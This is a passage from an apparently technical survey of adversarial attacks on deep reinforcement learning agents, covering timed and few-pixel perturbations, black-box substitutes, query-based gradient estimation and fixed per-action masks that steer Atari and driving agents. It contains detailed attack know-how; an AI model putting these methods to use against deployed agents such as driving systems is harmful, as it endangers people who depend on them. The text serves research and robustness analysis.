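| Alters a frame only when the agent's value estimate is above 1.4 | Strong |

Kos and Song reasoned that an attacker should alter frames when the agent is close to earning a reward. They identified these moments with the value estimate, the second output of an A3C network, which predicts the return from the current situation onwards. The timed attack altered about 120 frames per episode and did much more damage than an attack on every tenth frame, which altered about 125. Because the two attacks altered almost the same number of frames, the difference in damage must come from the timing.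 The result covers only one game and one algorithm.

The value estimate can be high even when the next move doesn't matter. Suppose the agent has hit a winning shot and the ball is already past the opponent's paddle. The Q-values might be 1.90 for every action, the highest in the rally, although no action can now change the outcome. An attacker who uses the value estimate would alter this frame without affecting the result, while one who uses the preference gap would see a gap of zero and wait. The value estimate probably works in Pong because it also rises while the agent is preparing such a shot.

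Later work on very different agents also found that attacks are weak when they alter frames only at regular intervals. In *ARB4WM*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) attacked agents that learn a model of their surroundings and carry a memory from one step to the next. One of their attacks lowers the agent's estimate of its own future return. They tested it against the agent R2-Dreamer on four simulated control tasks. Averaged over budgets from 0 to 0.12, the attack left 44% of the maximum score when it altered every frame, 68% with every second frame, 89% with every fourth and 94% with every sixth. Random noise on every sixth frame left 96%. The agent apparently recovers if it sees several clean images in a row. A DQN that stacks four observations has less time to recover, because a change to one observation stays in its input for four decisions.

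Kos and Song also continued training their Pong agent while adding random noise or FGSM perturbations to every frame. When the noise or perturbations were large enough, the agent learned to withstand FGSM attacks, including some larger than those it had trained on. They called these results preliminary and warned that slower, more thorough attacks might still succeed.

Their pictures of the agent's choices support the warning. They varied a single Pong frame in two directions, that of the FGSM perturbation and a random one, and coloured each point of the resulting plane by the action the agent chose there. The plane was a patchwork in which a small step could change the action, and it seemed even more fragmented after retraining. An agent can therefore resist one kind of perturbation while remaining sensitive to small changes in other directions.

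### Predicting the damage several steps ahead

The preference gap and the value estimate describe only the current moment. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020) looked further ahead in *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In their critical point attack, the attacker trains a model of the game and uses it at each step to compare the future in which the agent plays undisturbed with futures in which the attacker forces the agent's next N actions. There is one forced future for every combination of actions, so in Pong, with six actions and N = 2, there are 36.

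The attacker scores each combination by

DAM = |T(s′) − T(s)|,

where s is the predicted undisturbed situation, s′ the predicted situation after the attack, and T a measure of danger that the attacker has to design for each game. For Breakout, Sun and colleagues multiplied the distance between paddle and ball by the probability that the ball was falling to the bottom. If a combination scores above a threshold, the attacker carries it out, and otherwise waits for the next step. The threshold needs some care, since a low one triggers weak attacks and a high one may never trigger any.

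In their second method, the antagonist attack, another agent learns when to attack and which action to make the victim take, so the method needs no hand-made measure of danger. This agent's reward is the victim's reward with the sign reversed, and it may attack only a limited number of times per episode.

Sun and colleagues compared both methods with the preference gap in Pong and Breakout. The victims were A3C agents, so the counts below may not hold for DQNs:

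| Method | Steps in Pong | Steps in Breakout |
|---|---|---|
| Critical point | 2 | 2 |
| Antagonist | 3 | 3 |
| Preference gap | 6 | 5 |

These numbers seem to refer to one rally or one life. Sun and colleagues say so for the antagonist, and they give the attack rate for the preference gap in Pong as 9%, or six steps out of about 67. Their comparison of their own two steps with the 25% of steps that Lin and colleagues reported exaggerates the progress. The 25% is an average over five games that did not include Breakout, and when Sun and colleagues ran the preference-gap attack themselves, it needed only 9% of steps in Pong and 4.5% in Breakout. In these two games, the number of attacked steps fell from five or six to two or three.

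The weakness of the preference gap was clearer in the driving simulator TORCS, where the attacker who used it altered about 80 of 400 steps, many of them on a straight road. The agent strongly preferred one action on straight road because it was earning a lot of reward, although a brief mistake would have done little harm. The critical point attacker tended to wait until the car was near a corner, where one forced action was enough to cause a crash. For this comparison, Sun and colleagues trained an A3C agent that chose from a list of steering angles, because the preference gap does not work with continuous steering.

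Attacks that alter fewer frames have other requirements. For the Atari games, Sun and colleagues predicted the contents of the console's memory instead of images, since memory holds facts such as the ball's position. They trained the prediction model on about 20 million frames. They also relied on Carlini and Wagner's method to produce the chosen action every time, which a strict limit on the size of the perturbation would not guarantee. *Less is More* (2024), on attacks against driving agents, reports cases where FGSM failed to produce the chosen action. Even so, an attacker in that study that learned when to attack caused collisions in more than 70% of episodes, in most cases within three or four altered steps, or about 10% of an episode.

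Altering fewer frames can do more damage. Qiaoben and colleagues (2021) report in *Strategically-Timed State-Observation Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* that, in continuous control tasks, an attacker who learned which frames to alter did better than one who altered them all. This can happen because a perturbation that looks harmful at one step may push the agent into a state that helps it later. A method by He and colleagues addresses the same weakness by generating each perturbation with a network that takes the earlier ones into account. They report a gain of about 3% over earlier attacks that also target long-term reward.

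### A few pixels in a few frames

An attacker who alters only a few frames may still change all 28,224 numbers in the network input each time. *Minimalistic Attacks* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2019) limited the number of pixels as well as the number of frames. The l1 attacker of 2017 had already concentrated the change on a small part of the input, using the gradient to choose the pixels. The attacker in *Minimalistic Attacks* had no access to the gradient and could only submit inputs to the victim and read the probability of each action, computed with a softmax for a DQN.

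For each attacked frame, the attacker looks for positions and grey levels that maximise

D = (highest probability of any other action) − (probability of the original action).

The agent changes its action exactly when D is above zero. The search uses a genetic algorithm, which starts with ten random candidates, keeps the best two, combines and randomly varies candidates to make new ones, and stops when D is positive or it has used 400 queries. The new grey level may be anything from black to white, so the perturbation is limited only by the number of pixels.

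To choose the frames, Qu and colleagues used the entropy of the action probabilities,

ζ = −Σ π(a) log π(a) / log m,

where m is the number of actions. It is 1 when all actions are equally likely and close to 0 when the agent is nearly certain, and the attacker strikes when it is below a threshold. In the invented Pong frames, ζ is almost exactly 1 when the ball is far away and 0.72 when it is near the paddle.

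One study attacked agents trained with DQN, PPO, A2C and ACKTR (a relative of A2C) in Pong, Breakout, Space Invaders, Seaquest, Qbert and Beam Rider. In most games, changing four pixels or fewer in each attacked frame fooled the agents almost completely. Changing two pixels reduced the DQN agent's return in Qbert from 10,000 to 0. In Breakout, changing a single pixel, about 0.01% of an 84 by 84 image, cut every agent's return by more than half.

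The smallest attack on a DQN was also in Breakout. Changing one pixel in an average of six frames cut the return from 224 to 13.7. The average game lasted 535 frames, so the attacker altered about 1% of the frames and six of about 3.8 million pixels. Breakout gives the player five lives, so if the attacks caused all the losses, the attacker altered little more than one frame per life. The PPO agent's return also fell sharply, but with 27 frames altered.

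In the same experiments, the effect of a timing rule depended on the type of agent. A threshold of 0.3 reduced the returns of the PPO, A2C and ACKTR agents to zero in Breakout. In Pong and Seaquest, the DQN's return hardly moved until the threshold was close to 1. Qu and colleagues attributed this to the way they derived probabilities from Q-values, which left few frames below a given threshold. An attacker with a threshold of 0.3 would also ignore the invented frame with the ball near the paddle, even though a wrong move there loses up to 2.20. A DQN may therefore look robust in such a test because it faced fewer attacks.

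Lin and colleagues found DQNs more vulnerable than A3C agents in every game but Pong and suggested that stronger agents may be more robust. Qu and colleagues found a counterexample in Space Invaders. Without an attack, the A2C agent scored higher than the DQN, but its return fell faster as more pixels were altered.

### How much of the fragility lies in the network

The low frame counts are due as much to the games as to the networks. A Breakout player can lose a life only when the ball comes down, and a person whose view was distorted at those moments would miss the ball too. We can therefore infer little from a count of 1% about how easily an attacker could change the agent's action in the other 99% of frames. Many of those actions may be just as easy to change, with no effect on the score.

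The timing rules direct the attacker to frames in which the Q-values are far apart, where the agent's choice of action should be hardest to change. In the invented example, the gap between the top two actions is 1.10 in the second frame, compared with 0.02 in the first. Attackers succeeded in these frames with changes of under two grey levels, or with a single pixel, which is stronger evidence that the network is fragile than changing the action when the top two Q-values are nearly equal.

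A simpler explanation for the single-pixel result in Breakout may be that the pixel looked like a second ball. The ball is only a pixel or two in size in an 84 by 84 image, so the agent may have reacted to one bright pixel as the Pong agent did to the fake ball that the l1 attack produced. If so, the attack depends on the ball being drawn with so few pixels, and it might not work in a game with larger objects.

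Lin et al., Qu et al. and Sun et al. all argue that rare attacks are harder to detect. This is plausible, but none of them tested it against a detector. A program that looks for isolated bright points would also spot a single white pixel on a black background more easily than a faint haze.

### Why the attacker still needs live control of the image

An attacker who alters only six frames still has to monitor the rest, because the preference gap, the value estimate and the entropy each require a pass through the victim's network, or a good copy of it, on the clean input at every decision. Once the attacker decides to act, it must find a perturbation and write it into the image before the agent reads it. A search that uses all 400 queries would have to run at 6,000 queries per second to keep up with 15 decisions per second.

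Two methods reduce the computation an attack needs. Qu and colleagues sped up their search considerably by adding the perturbation from the previously attacked frame to the first ten candidates, and sometimes that perturbation worked without any search. The attack by He and colleagues produces each perturbation in a single pass through a trained network. Both methods still require an attacker who can write to the image while the game is running.

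Qu and colleagues suggested that changing a few pixels is more realistic in the physical world than changing all of them, and gave the example of a sticker on a stop sign. Their experiments do not test this, because the genetic algorithm could pick new positions and grey levels for every attacked frame. A sticker, like any patch, stays in one place, so it also appears in frames where it is useless or even helps the agent. The perturbations that Kos and Song reused in Pong are closer to a patch, since the same pattern worked on several frames in a row, but they still replaced it every ten frames.

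## Experiments without access to the network's weights

Most of the attackers described so far could read the victim's weights. A black-box attacker has to train a substitute network or query the victim instead. Training a substitute requires data, which the attacker can get by playing the game or watching the victim play. Querying requires no training, but the attacker needs a copy of the agent or a connection to it.

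Not having the weights makes a perturbation harder to compute, but with either option, the attackers in these experiments still deliver it by writing it into the victim's input.

### A replica that learns alongside the victim

In *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks*, Behzadan and Munir (2017) attacked a DQN that was still in training, so its weights changed during the attack. Their goal, which they called policy induction, was to lead the DQN into a strategy the attacker had chosen.

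The attacker knows the format of the images, the reward, and roughly how often the victim updates its target network. The target network is a second copy of the Q-network that the training program holds fixed between updates and uses to compute the right side of the Bellman equation. The attacker does not know the victim's architecture but can guess that an agent playing from images has convolutional layers.

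Before the victim starts learning, the attacker trains a separate DQN with the reward reversed, so that it learns to lose. The attacker also sets up a replica of the victim with random weights. The attack then repeats four steps at every decision:

1. Record the victim's last input, its action, the reward and the next input.
2. Look up the action that the losing DQN would take on the next input.
3. Compute a perturbation that gives this action the highest value in the replica.
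4. Train the replica on the altered experience and pass the altered input to the victim.

The perturbation harms both the victim's choice of action and its learning, because the victim chooses its next action from the altered input and also uses that input's value in the Bellman equation.

Behzadan and Munir tested this on a Python version of Pong, not the Atari original. The agent received eight 80-by-80-pixel images per second, stacked in fours, and chose among three actions. After about 16 hours of normal training, it won 51% of its games against a simple programmed opponent.

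They first checked whether perturbations transfer between networks. At intervals during training, they took 100 inputs from the victim's stored experience and used FGSM and the Jacobian saliency map algorithm (JSMA) to induce a randomly chosen wrong action. JSMA identifies the pixels that most affect a chosen output. It succeeded every time, while the success rate of FGSM fell by about one percentage point per 100,000 observations of training. More than 70% of the perturbations from either method also affected a second network. That network had a similar architecture and had learned from the same stored experience, so the test was close to the easiest case for the attacker.

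In the full attack, the victim's reward soon fell below that of an undisturbed agent, and the victim kept losing. The attacker altered the victim's input until the end, so the result does not separate the effect of what the victim had learned from the immediate effect of the perturbations. To separate the two, Behzadan and Munir would have had to let the victim play on clean images afterwards.

The assumptions are demanding because the attacker has to intercept each game image throughout training and alter it before the learner receives it. Behzadan and Munir suggest that an attacker in the physical world could rearrange objects or shine a laser pointer at certain spots, but they tested neither.

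### Learning from recordings of the victim's play

Huang and colleagues gave their black-box attackers access to the game in which the victim had trained. Inkawhich, Chen and Li (2020), in *Snooping Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, took that access away. Their attacker can't play the game and only eavesdrops on the victim while it plays. They imagined a vehicle that sends its camera images over a wireless network to a server, which runs the agent and returns the actions on a separate channel. Some of these signals may be encrypted, so they defined four attackers by what each can observe:

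| Threat model | What the attacker sees | Substitute | What the substitute learns to predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | Network inputs | "Psychic" | The next image |
| SR | Network inputs and rewards | "Assessor" | The discounted return from here on |
| SA | Network inputs and actions | "Imitator" | The victim's action |
| SRA | All three | Any of the above | As above, with better timing of the attack |

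These substitutes learn to predict the next image, the return or the victim's action, not to play the game. Inkawhich and colleagues still expected their perturbations to transfer, because a network that learns a related task should rely on similar parts of the image. In Pong, for example, all three predictions depend on the ball's position.

The imitator has the victim's actions as labels, so an attacker can use FGSM on it as on a classifier. The psychic and the assessor output numbers, and comparing a network's output with itself gives a loss and a gradient of zero. Inkawhich and colleagues therefore added a small constant to the output and used the result as the correct answer. If the constant is positive, FGSM alters the image to lower the assessor's prediction, making the situation look worse.

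The victims were DQN and PPO agents in Pong, Breakout, Space Invaders and Seaquest. Small random noise was enough to hurt agents trained on clean images, so Inkawhich and colleagues trained the victims with random noise. This makes it much less likely that the mere presence of noise caused the damage. They also used the smaller 2013 network for the imitator and the assessor. It differed from the victims' networks, which removed an advantage that Huang and colleagues had given their attackers.

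The imitator did the most damage of the three substitutes. In every game, its perturbations were about as effective as those from a full agent trained in the game with the victim's architecture. The assessor generally needed a larger ε to do the same damage. The psychic was usually weaker than the imitator but roughly matched it in Breakout, where the next image follows almost entirely from the current one and the agent's move. In the other games, the psychic also has to predict the movement of objects the agent doesn't control, such as the opponent's paddle in Pong.

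These results are strong for attackers who know so little, but their perturbations may be large. The l-infinity perturbation that Inkawhich and colleagues show for Pong has ε = 0.03, which is almost eight grey levels and thirty times the size that often halved returns in 2017. The attackers also need long recordings. The training program collected 100,000 examples at a time, trained on them for 30 passes in batches of 64, and repeated this for up to 2.5 million training iterations in total. If an iteration is one batch, the maximum is about 5.3 million decisions, or four days of play at 15 decisions per second.

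Inkawhich and colleagues were surprised to find that an attack that takes several gradient steps and accumulates momentum transferred no better than a single-step attack. They suggest that repeated steps fit the perturbation too closely to the substitute. In their work on continuous control, He and colleagues also attribute poor transfer to this kind of overfitting, as well as to gradients that do not match how the victim makes decisions. Even single-step FGSM lost much of its effect in their tasks when they computed it on a substitute.

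### Timing an attack from recordings

The SRA attacker can also choose when to act. For this, Inkawhich and colleagues combined two substitutes. A version of the psychic that takes an action as input predicts the next image for each possible action, and the assessor estimates the return from each predicted image. The attacker then applies the preference-gap rule of Lin and colleagues to these estimates. The imitator's output is a poor guide to timing because it shows how consistently the victim picks an action, not how much return the victim would lose by picking another.

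Over 30,000 steps, this did markedly more damage than attacking at random steps with perturbations from the same imitator. Lin and colleagues had left out this comparison, which supports their idea that timing matters. Their own rule did even more damage when the attacker used an agent trained in the game, but that attacker also had better perturbations, so the difference does not come from timing alone.

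### Estimating a gradient from queries

In *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by Pan, Xiao and colleagues, the attacker submits images to the victim agent and reads its Q-values. The researchers consider this access realistic if a company ships a working copy of the agent to customers or offers it as an online service.

The attacker estimates the gradient by finite differences. For each pixel i, the attacker submits the image once with that pixel slightly brighter and once with it slightly darker, and computes

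∂L/∂xᵢ ≈ [L(x + δeᵢ) − L(x − δeᵢ)] / 2δ,

where L is the loss, δ is the size of the test change and eᵢ means that only pixel i changes. For the two-pixel classifier g(x) = 3x₁ − 2x₂ at (0.5, 0.5), a δ of 0.01 on the first pixel gives values of 0.53 and 0.47. The difference of 0.06 divided by 0.02 is 3, the correct weight. For a DQN, Pan and colleagues chose a loss that steers the victim towards the action with the lowest Q-value, the same target that Pattanaik and colleagues had proposed.

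An 84 by 84 image has 7,056 pixels, so an estimate that uses two queries per pixel takes 14,112 queries. At 15 decisions per second, a new estimate for every decision would take more than 200,000 queries per second. The pixel search by Qu and colleagues needed at most 400 queries per frame, but it only had to find a few pixels that changed the action.

This method needs the Q-values, but a shipped product may reveal only the agent's action. A tiny change to one pixel almost never changes the action, so both queries would return the same action and the estimated gradient would be zero. Zhang (2024), in *Adversarial Machine Learning and Defenses for Automated and Connected Vehicles*, a master's thesis at the University of Waterloo, describes an alternative, the Boundary Attack on classifiers. It starts from an image that already leads to a wrong output and moves it as close to the original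 as possible while keeping the output wrong. Pan and colleagues did not test an attacker who sees only actions, so their results assume more access than many real services would give.

### Fewer queries per image

To save queries, Pan and colleagues relied on the fact that pixels with large gradients tend to lie next to each other. Their adaptive sampling works as follows:

1. Pick some pixels at random and estimate their gradients with two queries each.
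2. Keep the pixels whose gradient is at least a threshold θ.
3. Estimate the gradients of their neighbours, unless the attacker already has them.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new pixels.

Pan and colleagues prove that adaptive sampling finds large gradients more efficiently than random sampling under a mild condition. If 10% of all pixels have gradients above the threshold, a random pick finds one 10% of the time. Adaptive sampling does better as long as fewer than 90% of the pixels just above the threshold have a neighbour below it. The proof also assumes that the gradients of neighbouring pixels never differ by more than a fixed amount, so the neighbours of pixels far above the threshold are also above it.

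They measured the savings with a DQN in the driving simulator TORCS. The table shows the reward over the first 500 frames at ε = 0.05, with a new perturbation for each frame:

| Attack | Queries per image | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 571.4 |
| Adaptive sampling, 10 rounds | 1,233 | 220.6 |
| Adaptive sampling, 20 rounds | 2,042 | 89.8 |
| Adaptive sampling, 40 rounds | 3,513 | 43.2 |
| Full finite differences | 14,112 | 11.9 |
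| FGSM through a substitute | 0 | 45.2 |
| FGSM with the victim's weights | 0 | 5.8 |

Adaptive sampling did about as much damage as the substitute while using a quarter of the queries. The attack is weaker with fewer rounds, partly because the attacker leaves pixels unchanged if their gradients are unknown. Ten rounds give estimates for at most 617 pixels, about 9% of the image. A larger perturbation can make up for this, and at ε = 0.10, ten rounds cut the reward to 22.3. The most thorough setting, with 100 rounds, needed about 6,000 queries per image.

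Even 1,233 queries per decision is a lot for a game that runs in real time, and Pan and colleagues themselves describe the method as slow. Researchers are still working on more efficient querying, for example in *SEBA* (2025), a paper on black-box attacks against agents that learn from images.

### One estimate for all later frames

Pan and colleagues saved far more by reusing one perturbation across frames. Their sequential attack averages the gradients over the first k frames, computes one perturbation and adds it to every later frame. Kos and Song had already reused perturbations in Pong, but only for ten frames at a time.

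In TORCS, reusing a perturbation worked almost as well as computing a new one every time. With ε = 0.05 and gradients from the first ten frames, the reward fell to 9.4 when the gradients were estimated by finite differences and to 8.6 when they were computed from the victim's weights. Random noise of the same size left the reward at 581.7, so the size of the perturbation alone does not explain the drop.

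The attacker can also use only some of the k frames. Pan and colleagues chose the 20% in which the Q-values varied most across actions, much as Lin and colleagues had looked for frames in which the agent had a strong preference among actions. Attacking 12 of the first 60 frames this way reduced the reward to 30.3, while attacking the 12 in which the Q-values varied least reduced it only to 302.5. When k was 10, only two frames were attacked, and even the best choice of frames left a reward of 400.8.

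They support the selection with a theorem that altering a frame with more varied Q-values lowers the expected return at least as much as altering one with less varied Q-values. But the theorem is about which frame to alter, and the attacker here uses the selected frames to design a pattern for other frames. The TORCS results therefore support the method better than the theorem does.

For Atari, Pan and colleagues combined these savings, using 12 of the first 60 frames and adaptive sampling with 100 rounds. At about 6,000 queries per frame, that is some 72,000 queries in total, compared with 7 million for full estimation on 500 frames. The victims were DQNs, and the scores cover only the first 500 frames:

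| | No attack | FGSM, weights known | FGSM through a substitute | Full finite differences | One perturbation reused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, ε = 0.005 or 0.01 | 6.0 | −14.0 | −14.0 | −13.0 | −9.0 |
| Enduro, ε = 0.005 | 43.0 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 27.0 |
| Enduro, ε = 0.01 | 43.0 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 11.0 |

Full estimation did almost exactly as much damage as FGSM with the victim's weights. An attacker who can make enough queries can therefore use finite differences instead of the weights. The substitute also did well here, but Pan and colleagues trained it in the same game and with the same algorithm as the victim.

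The reused perturbation was weaker in both games, though in Pong part of the difference comes from its late start, which left the agent undisturbed for the first 60 frames. The other attacks lowered the agent's score by 19 or 20 points over 500 frames, or more than two points per 60 frames, so the late start accounts for about half of the gap between −13.0 and −9.0. In Enduro, a racing game, 60 undisturbed frames account for only about five points, far too few to explain a score of 27.0, so the pattern itself must have worked less well on later frames. The background in Pong never changes, but the road in Enduro bends and other cars come and go, so a pattern computed for the first few seconds may soon be out of place.

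Doubling the perturbation budget made the attack much more effective in Enduro and in HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot whose observations are not images. In HalfCheetah, the reused perturbation had no effect at ε = 0.005 but cut the reward from 8,257 to 1,498 at ε = 0.01. A perturbation that has to work on many inputs apparently needs a larger budget than one made for a single input.

Pan and colleagues do not report how much these scores varied between runs, and they tested random noise only in TORCS. The size of the differences in Atari is therefore uncertain, although random noise limited to one to three grey levels would be unlikely to do the same damage.

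### Queries against lane-changing agents

In the Waterloo thesis, Zhang attacked two agents that change lanes on a simulated highway, a DQN and an agent trained with deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), a related algorithm for continuous actions such as steering. The attack, ZO-SignSGD, estimates the gradient from the victim's outputs and, like FGSM, uses only its sign. It repeats this in many small steps.

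The attacker tried to make the car go straight, which is harmful when there is slower traffic ahead. The DQN's average reward fell from 310 to 108 (35% of the original), and the DDPG agent's fell from 232 to 45 (19%). In a preliminary test, training the agents on attacked inputs raised their reward under attack only slightly.

The driving experiment shows that query attacks also work outside games, and that an attacker can do a lot of damage by targeting the same action throughout. The DDPG agent lost a larger share of its reward, but one task and two algorithms are weak evidence about which algorithm is more fragile in general. Both agents drove only in simulation, and the attacker changed their inputs directly.

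### What an attacker could prepare in advance

An attacker who prints a pattern and puts it in front of a camera must finish the computation before the agent sees it, so the number of queries hardly matters. With a copy of the agent, the attacker can take a week to run 14,112 queries per image on thousands of images. Finite differences are therefore more practical for preparing a pattern than for attacking live. Pan and colleagues used them with adaptive sampling to design a printed patch for a robot.

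Training a substitute from recordings also suits such an attacker. For an Atari game, a long video of the screen would provide the images, and in Pong the paddle's movement largely reveals the actions. An attacker who sees only images might therefore be able to train a substitute, though Inkawhich and colleagues did not try this. Their wireless scenario is harder to justify. Someone who can rewrite the images on the way to the server could send entirely false ones, so small perturbations offer an advantage only if somebody checks the images.

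Timing rules don't help this attacker, and neither does Behzadan and Munir's attack, which computes a new perturbation at every step while the replica learns.

A prepared pattern has to work on images the attacker has not seen and, if it was computed using a substitute network, on a different network too. Pan and colleagues tested a fixed pattern on later frames, but they computed it from the victim's own outputs earlier in the same episode. The substitute attacks were tested on a different network, but with a new perturbation for every frame. A pattern that transfers only moderately well to new images and to a different network could fail when it has to do both at once.

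## Experiments with one fixed perturbation for all frames

Pan and colleagues reused one perturbation within an episode to save queries. Other researchers prepared perturbations before the game because they doubted that an attacker could compute and apply a new one for every frame. They objected that the attacker has to finish each computation before the next frame arrives, and that an attack on the whole network input changes images the agent has already stored.

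### The time between two frames

In *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Tekgul, Wang and colleagues timed several attacks on a DQN in Pong, using a workstation with a graphics card. The emulator draws a frame every 16.7 milliseconds, and about 16.3 of those remain for the attacker after the agent has chosen its action.

| Attack | Work before the game | Work during the game |
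|---|---|---|
| FGSM, recomputed every time | None | 1.3 ms per perturbation |
| One perturbation per episode, as in Pan and colleagues | None | 5.3 s, once per episode |
| One perturbation for all episodes | 5 to 138 s | 0.027 ms to add it |

FGSM took 2.1 milliseconds against PPO and A2C agents, which brings the average to about 1.8 milliseconds, still far below the limit. The attack that computes its perturbation during the episode takes 5.3 seconds. The agent makes about 80 decisions in that time, so the attacker has to freeze the game or leave those decisions unattacked.

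The 2021 version of the same paper called FGSM too slow because it compared the attack with the 0.4 milliseconds that the DQN takes to respond. The later version compares it with the time between frames, which is the better comparison because the attacker doesn't have to compute faster than the agent. The objection about time therefore doesn't rule out FGSM, though it still applies to slow searches, such as the Carlini and Wagner method that Lin and colleagues used, and perhaps to attackers with weaker computers.

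### Reading the agent's memory without writing to it

Hussenot, Geist and Pietquin (2019) raise the second objection in *Targeted Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents through Adversarial Observations*. They argue that an attacker who perturbs the whole network input rewrites the agent's memory, so the attack takes place inside the agent rather than between the game and the agent.

Rewriting the stack can also make the perturbation exceed its stated limit. If the software keeps the altered stack, the attacker can add up to ε to the same observation at each of four decisions, for a total of 4ε. With ε = 0.001, a pixel's value could change by up to 0.004.

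Tekgul and colleagues add that an attacker who can write to the agent's memory doesn't need carefully computed perturbations, because overwriting the memory would ruin the agent's play.

In *CopyCAT*, Hussenot, Geist and Pietquin (2020) instead propose a "read-only" setting. The attacker can read the victim's architecture and weights but can change only the newest observation, before the agent receives it.

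This attack still assumes that the attacker can read the network's weights, which is a lot of access. Hussenot and colleagues defend the assumption by noting that an attacker can train a substitute and hope that the perturbation transfers.

Restricting the attacker to the newest observation weakens the attack surprisingly little. In 2019, Hussenot and colleagues attacked Rainbow, an agent that combines several improvements to the DQN, in Space Invaders. They computed a new perturbation for each observation as it arrived, with budgets matched across norms as in the experiments by Huang and colleagues. A budget of about 0.0004 cut the return by more than half, and 0.0008 made Rainbow play no better than random. Huang and colleagues needed budgets of a similar size when they rewrote the whole stack. The result shows that the attacker doesn't need to rewrite frames already in the agent's memory.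 It doesn't show that the attack would work through a screen, because changes this small would mostly disappear in an 8-bit image.

They also tried adding one fixed mask to every observation. To compute it, they averaged the gradients over a recorded episode and took a single step, much as Pan and colleagues did. Under the l2 norm, the mask reduced DQN and Rainbow agents to random play with a budget of about 0.006, roughly seven times the budget needed when each observation had its own perturbation. Under the l-infinity norm, the mask was ineffective in Space Invaders.

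### One mask for each action

In CopyCAT, the attacker tries to make the victim follow a chosen target policy, not just earn a low return. The target policy can be any rule for choosing actions, such as a second trained network or a hand-written program.

Before the game, the attacker computes one mask for each action. The mask δₐ should make the victim choose action a whatever the screen shows. To find it, the attacker records observations while the victim plays and then maximises

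average of log π(a | oₜ + δₐ, earlier observations) − α‖δₐ‖₂, subject to ‖δₐ‖∞ < ε,

where the average runs over the recordings and π is the victim's action probability, computed with a softmax for a DQN. The first term rewards masks that make action a likely. The second discourages large masks, and α sets how strongly. (The 2020 paper prints a plus sign before α, which would reward large masks, but the 2019 version makes clear that the term is a penalty.) The optimiser takes many gradient steps on small batches of recordings and moves any value that exceeds ε back to the limit.

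During the game, three things happen at every decision:

1. The target policy looks at the game and chooses an action.
2. The attacker adds the mask for that action to the newest observation.
3. The victim receives the altered observation and, if the mask works, chooses the same action.

The attacker never computes a gradient during play. In a game with six actions, the attack consists of six stored images and a rule for switching between them.

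One mask can work on thousands of different images. If the network were linear, a mask would shift the difference between two Q-values by the same amount in every image. In the two invented Pong frames used earlier, the Q-value of moving down is 0.05 below that of moving up when the ball is far away, and 2.20 below it when the ball is near the paddle. A mask that raises the value of moving down by 1.0 relative to moving up would make the agent move down only in the first frame, while an increase of 2.5 would be enough for both.

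This also suggests why a fixed mask needs a larger budget than a perturbation computed for each frame: it has to be strong enough for the frames in which the agent most strongly prefers one action. Real networks are not linear, so the attacker has to train the mask on many recordings and test whether it works on new ones. Hussenot and colleagues suspect that a successful mask moves all observations into a region where the network chooses the same action.

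While the attack is running, the three older observations also carry masks, often for other actions. In 2019, Hussenot and colleagues added random noise to the older observations during training to account for this. The objective they published in 2020 leaves those observations clean, and the masks still worked.

### Making a DQN play like Rainbow

Hussenot and colleagues used DQNs as victims and a trained Rainbow agent as the target. They chose three games in which Rainbow scores clearly higher than a DQN: Space Invaders, HERO and Air Raid. Almost any disturbance can lower an agent's score, but a disturbed DQN is unlikely to reach Rainbow's score in these games unless it is making Rainbow's moves.

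They computed the masks from 10,000 observations, or about 11 minutes of play at 15 decisions per second. They tested each setting on five separately trained DQNs with 80 runs each. The emulator sometimes repeated the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one, so the agents could not replay a memorised game. Each game had only one Rainbow target, so it is unclear how much the results depend on the policy the attacker wants to impose.

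The comparison attack was a version of FGSM that pushes the victim towards Rainbow's action. It computed a new perturbation at every decision but, like CopyCAT, could change only the newest observation.

| | CopyCAT | FGSM towards the target's action |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbations | One per action, stored | New at every decision |
| Actions that match the target's | Over 99% | At most about 75% in Space Invaders |
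| Return reaches Rainbow's | Yes | Never |

CopyCAT reproduced Rainbow's return when the limit on each pixel's change, ε, was at least 0.04 (about ten grey levels) and the penalty on the mask's l2 norm was weak. Few pixels need to change by the full ε. In Space Invaders, with ε = 0.03, one mask that makes the agent do nothing had an l2 norm of 0.78. An FGSM perturbation with the same limit has a norm of 2.52 because it changes nearly every pixel by the full amount.

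FGSM takes one gradient step per frame, while CopyCAT computes its masks before the game with no time limit, so the gap between 99% and 75% does not show that fixed masks are better than perturbations made for each frame. In 2019, Hussenot and colleagues also tried methods that take several steps for each observation. These brought a DQN almost to Rainbow's return with a budget of around 0.006, much less than the fixed masks required. An attacker with enough time between frames would do better with a new perturbation for every observation.

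They then attacked untrained DQNs, whose weights were random. CopyCAT made these networks follow Rainbow too, so the good play must have come from the attacker. FGSM did at least as well as CopyCAT here, and the 2020 paper concludes that untrained networks are easier to fool. The 2019 version describes the same task as harder, because the attacks needed larger perturbations to bring an untrained network up to Rainbow's return. Both may be right, since a trained DQN already makes many good moves and leaves the attacker fewer to change, but each of those may be harder to change.

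### Why controlling 85% of the actions is not enough

With some settings, CopyCAT controlled about 85% of the victim's actions, yet the return never reached Rainbow's. That much control may be close to useless to someone who wants to steer an agent, although an image classifier that an attacker can fool 85% of the time is highly vulnerable.

This is partly because a plan takes many correct moves in a row. If failures were independent, an attacker who controls 85% of the actions would get ten consecutive moves right only 20% of the time, compared with 90% of the time for one who controls 99%. At 15 decisions per second, 85% control leaves more than two uncontrolled moves per second on average, and each can put the agent somewhere the target policy would not have gone.

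The failures are probably not independent either. A mask that is slightly too weak fails in frames where another action has a much higher Q-value, as in the example with the ball near the paddle. Those frames often decide the score, so an attacker may fail to control the most important moves even while controlling thousands of others.

The percentage of matching actions also starts above zero, because two agents that play the same game well often agree without any attack. Hussenot and colleagues therefore judged success by the return as well as by this percentage. A matching return is convincing together with 99% matching actions, but alone it would be weak evidence, since different ways of playing can earn the same score.

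### A preliminary test on unknown weights

Hussenot and colleagues also tried CopyCAT without access to the victim's weights, but only in Air Raid. The attacker had four substitute DQNs, trained with the victim's algorithm, and could submit inputs to the victim.

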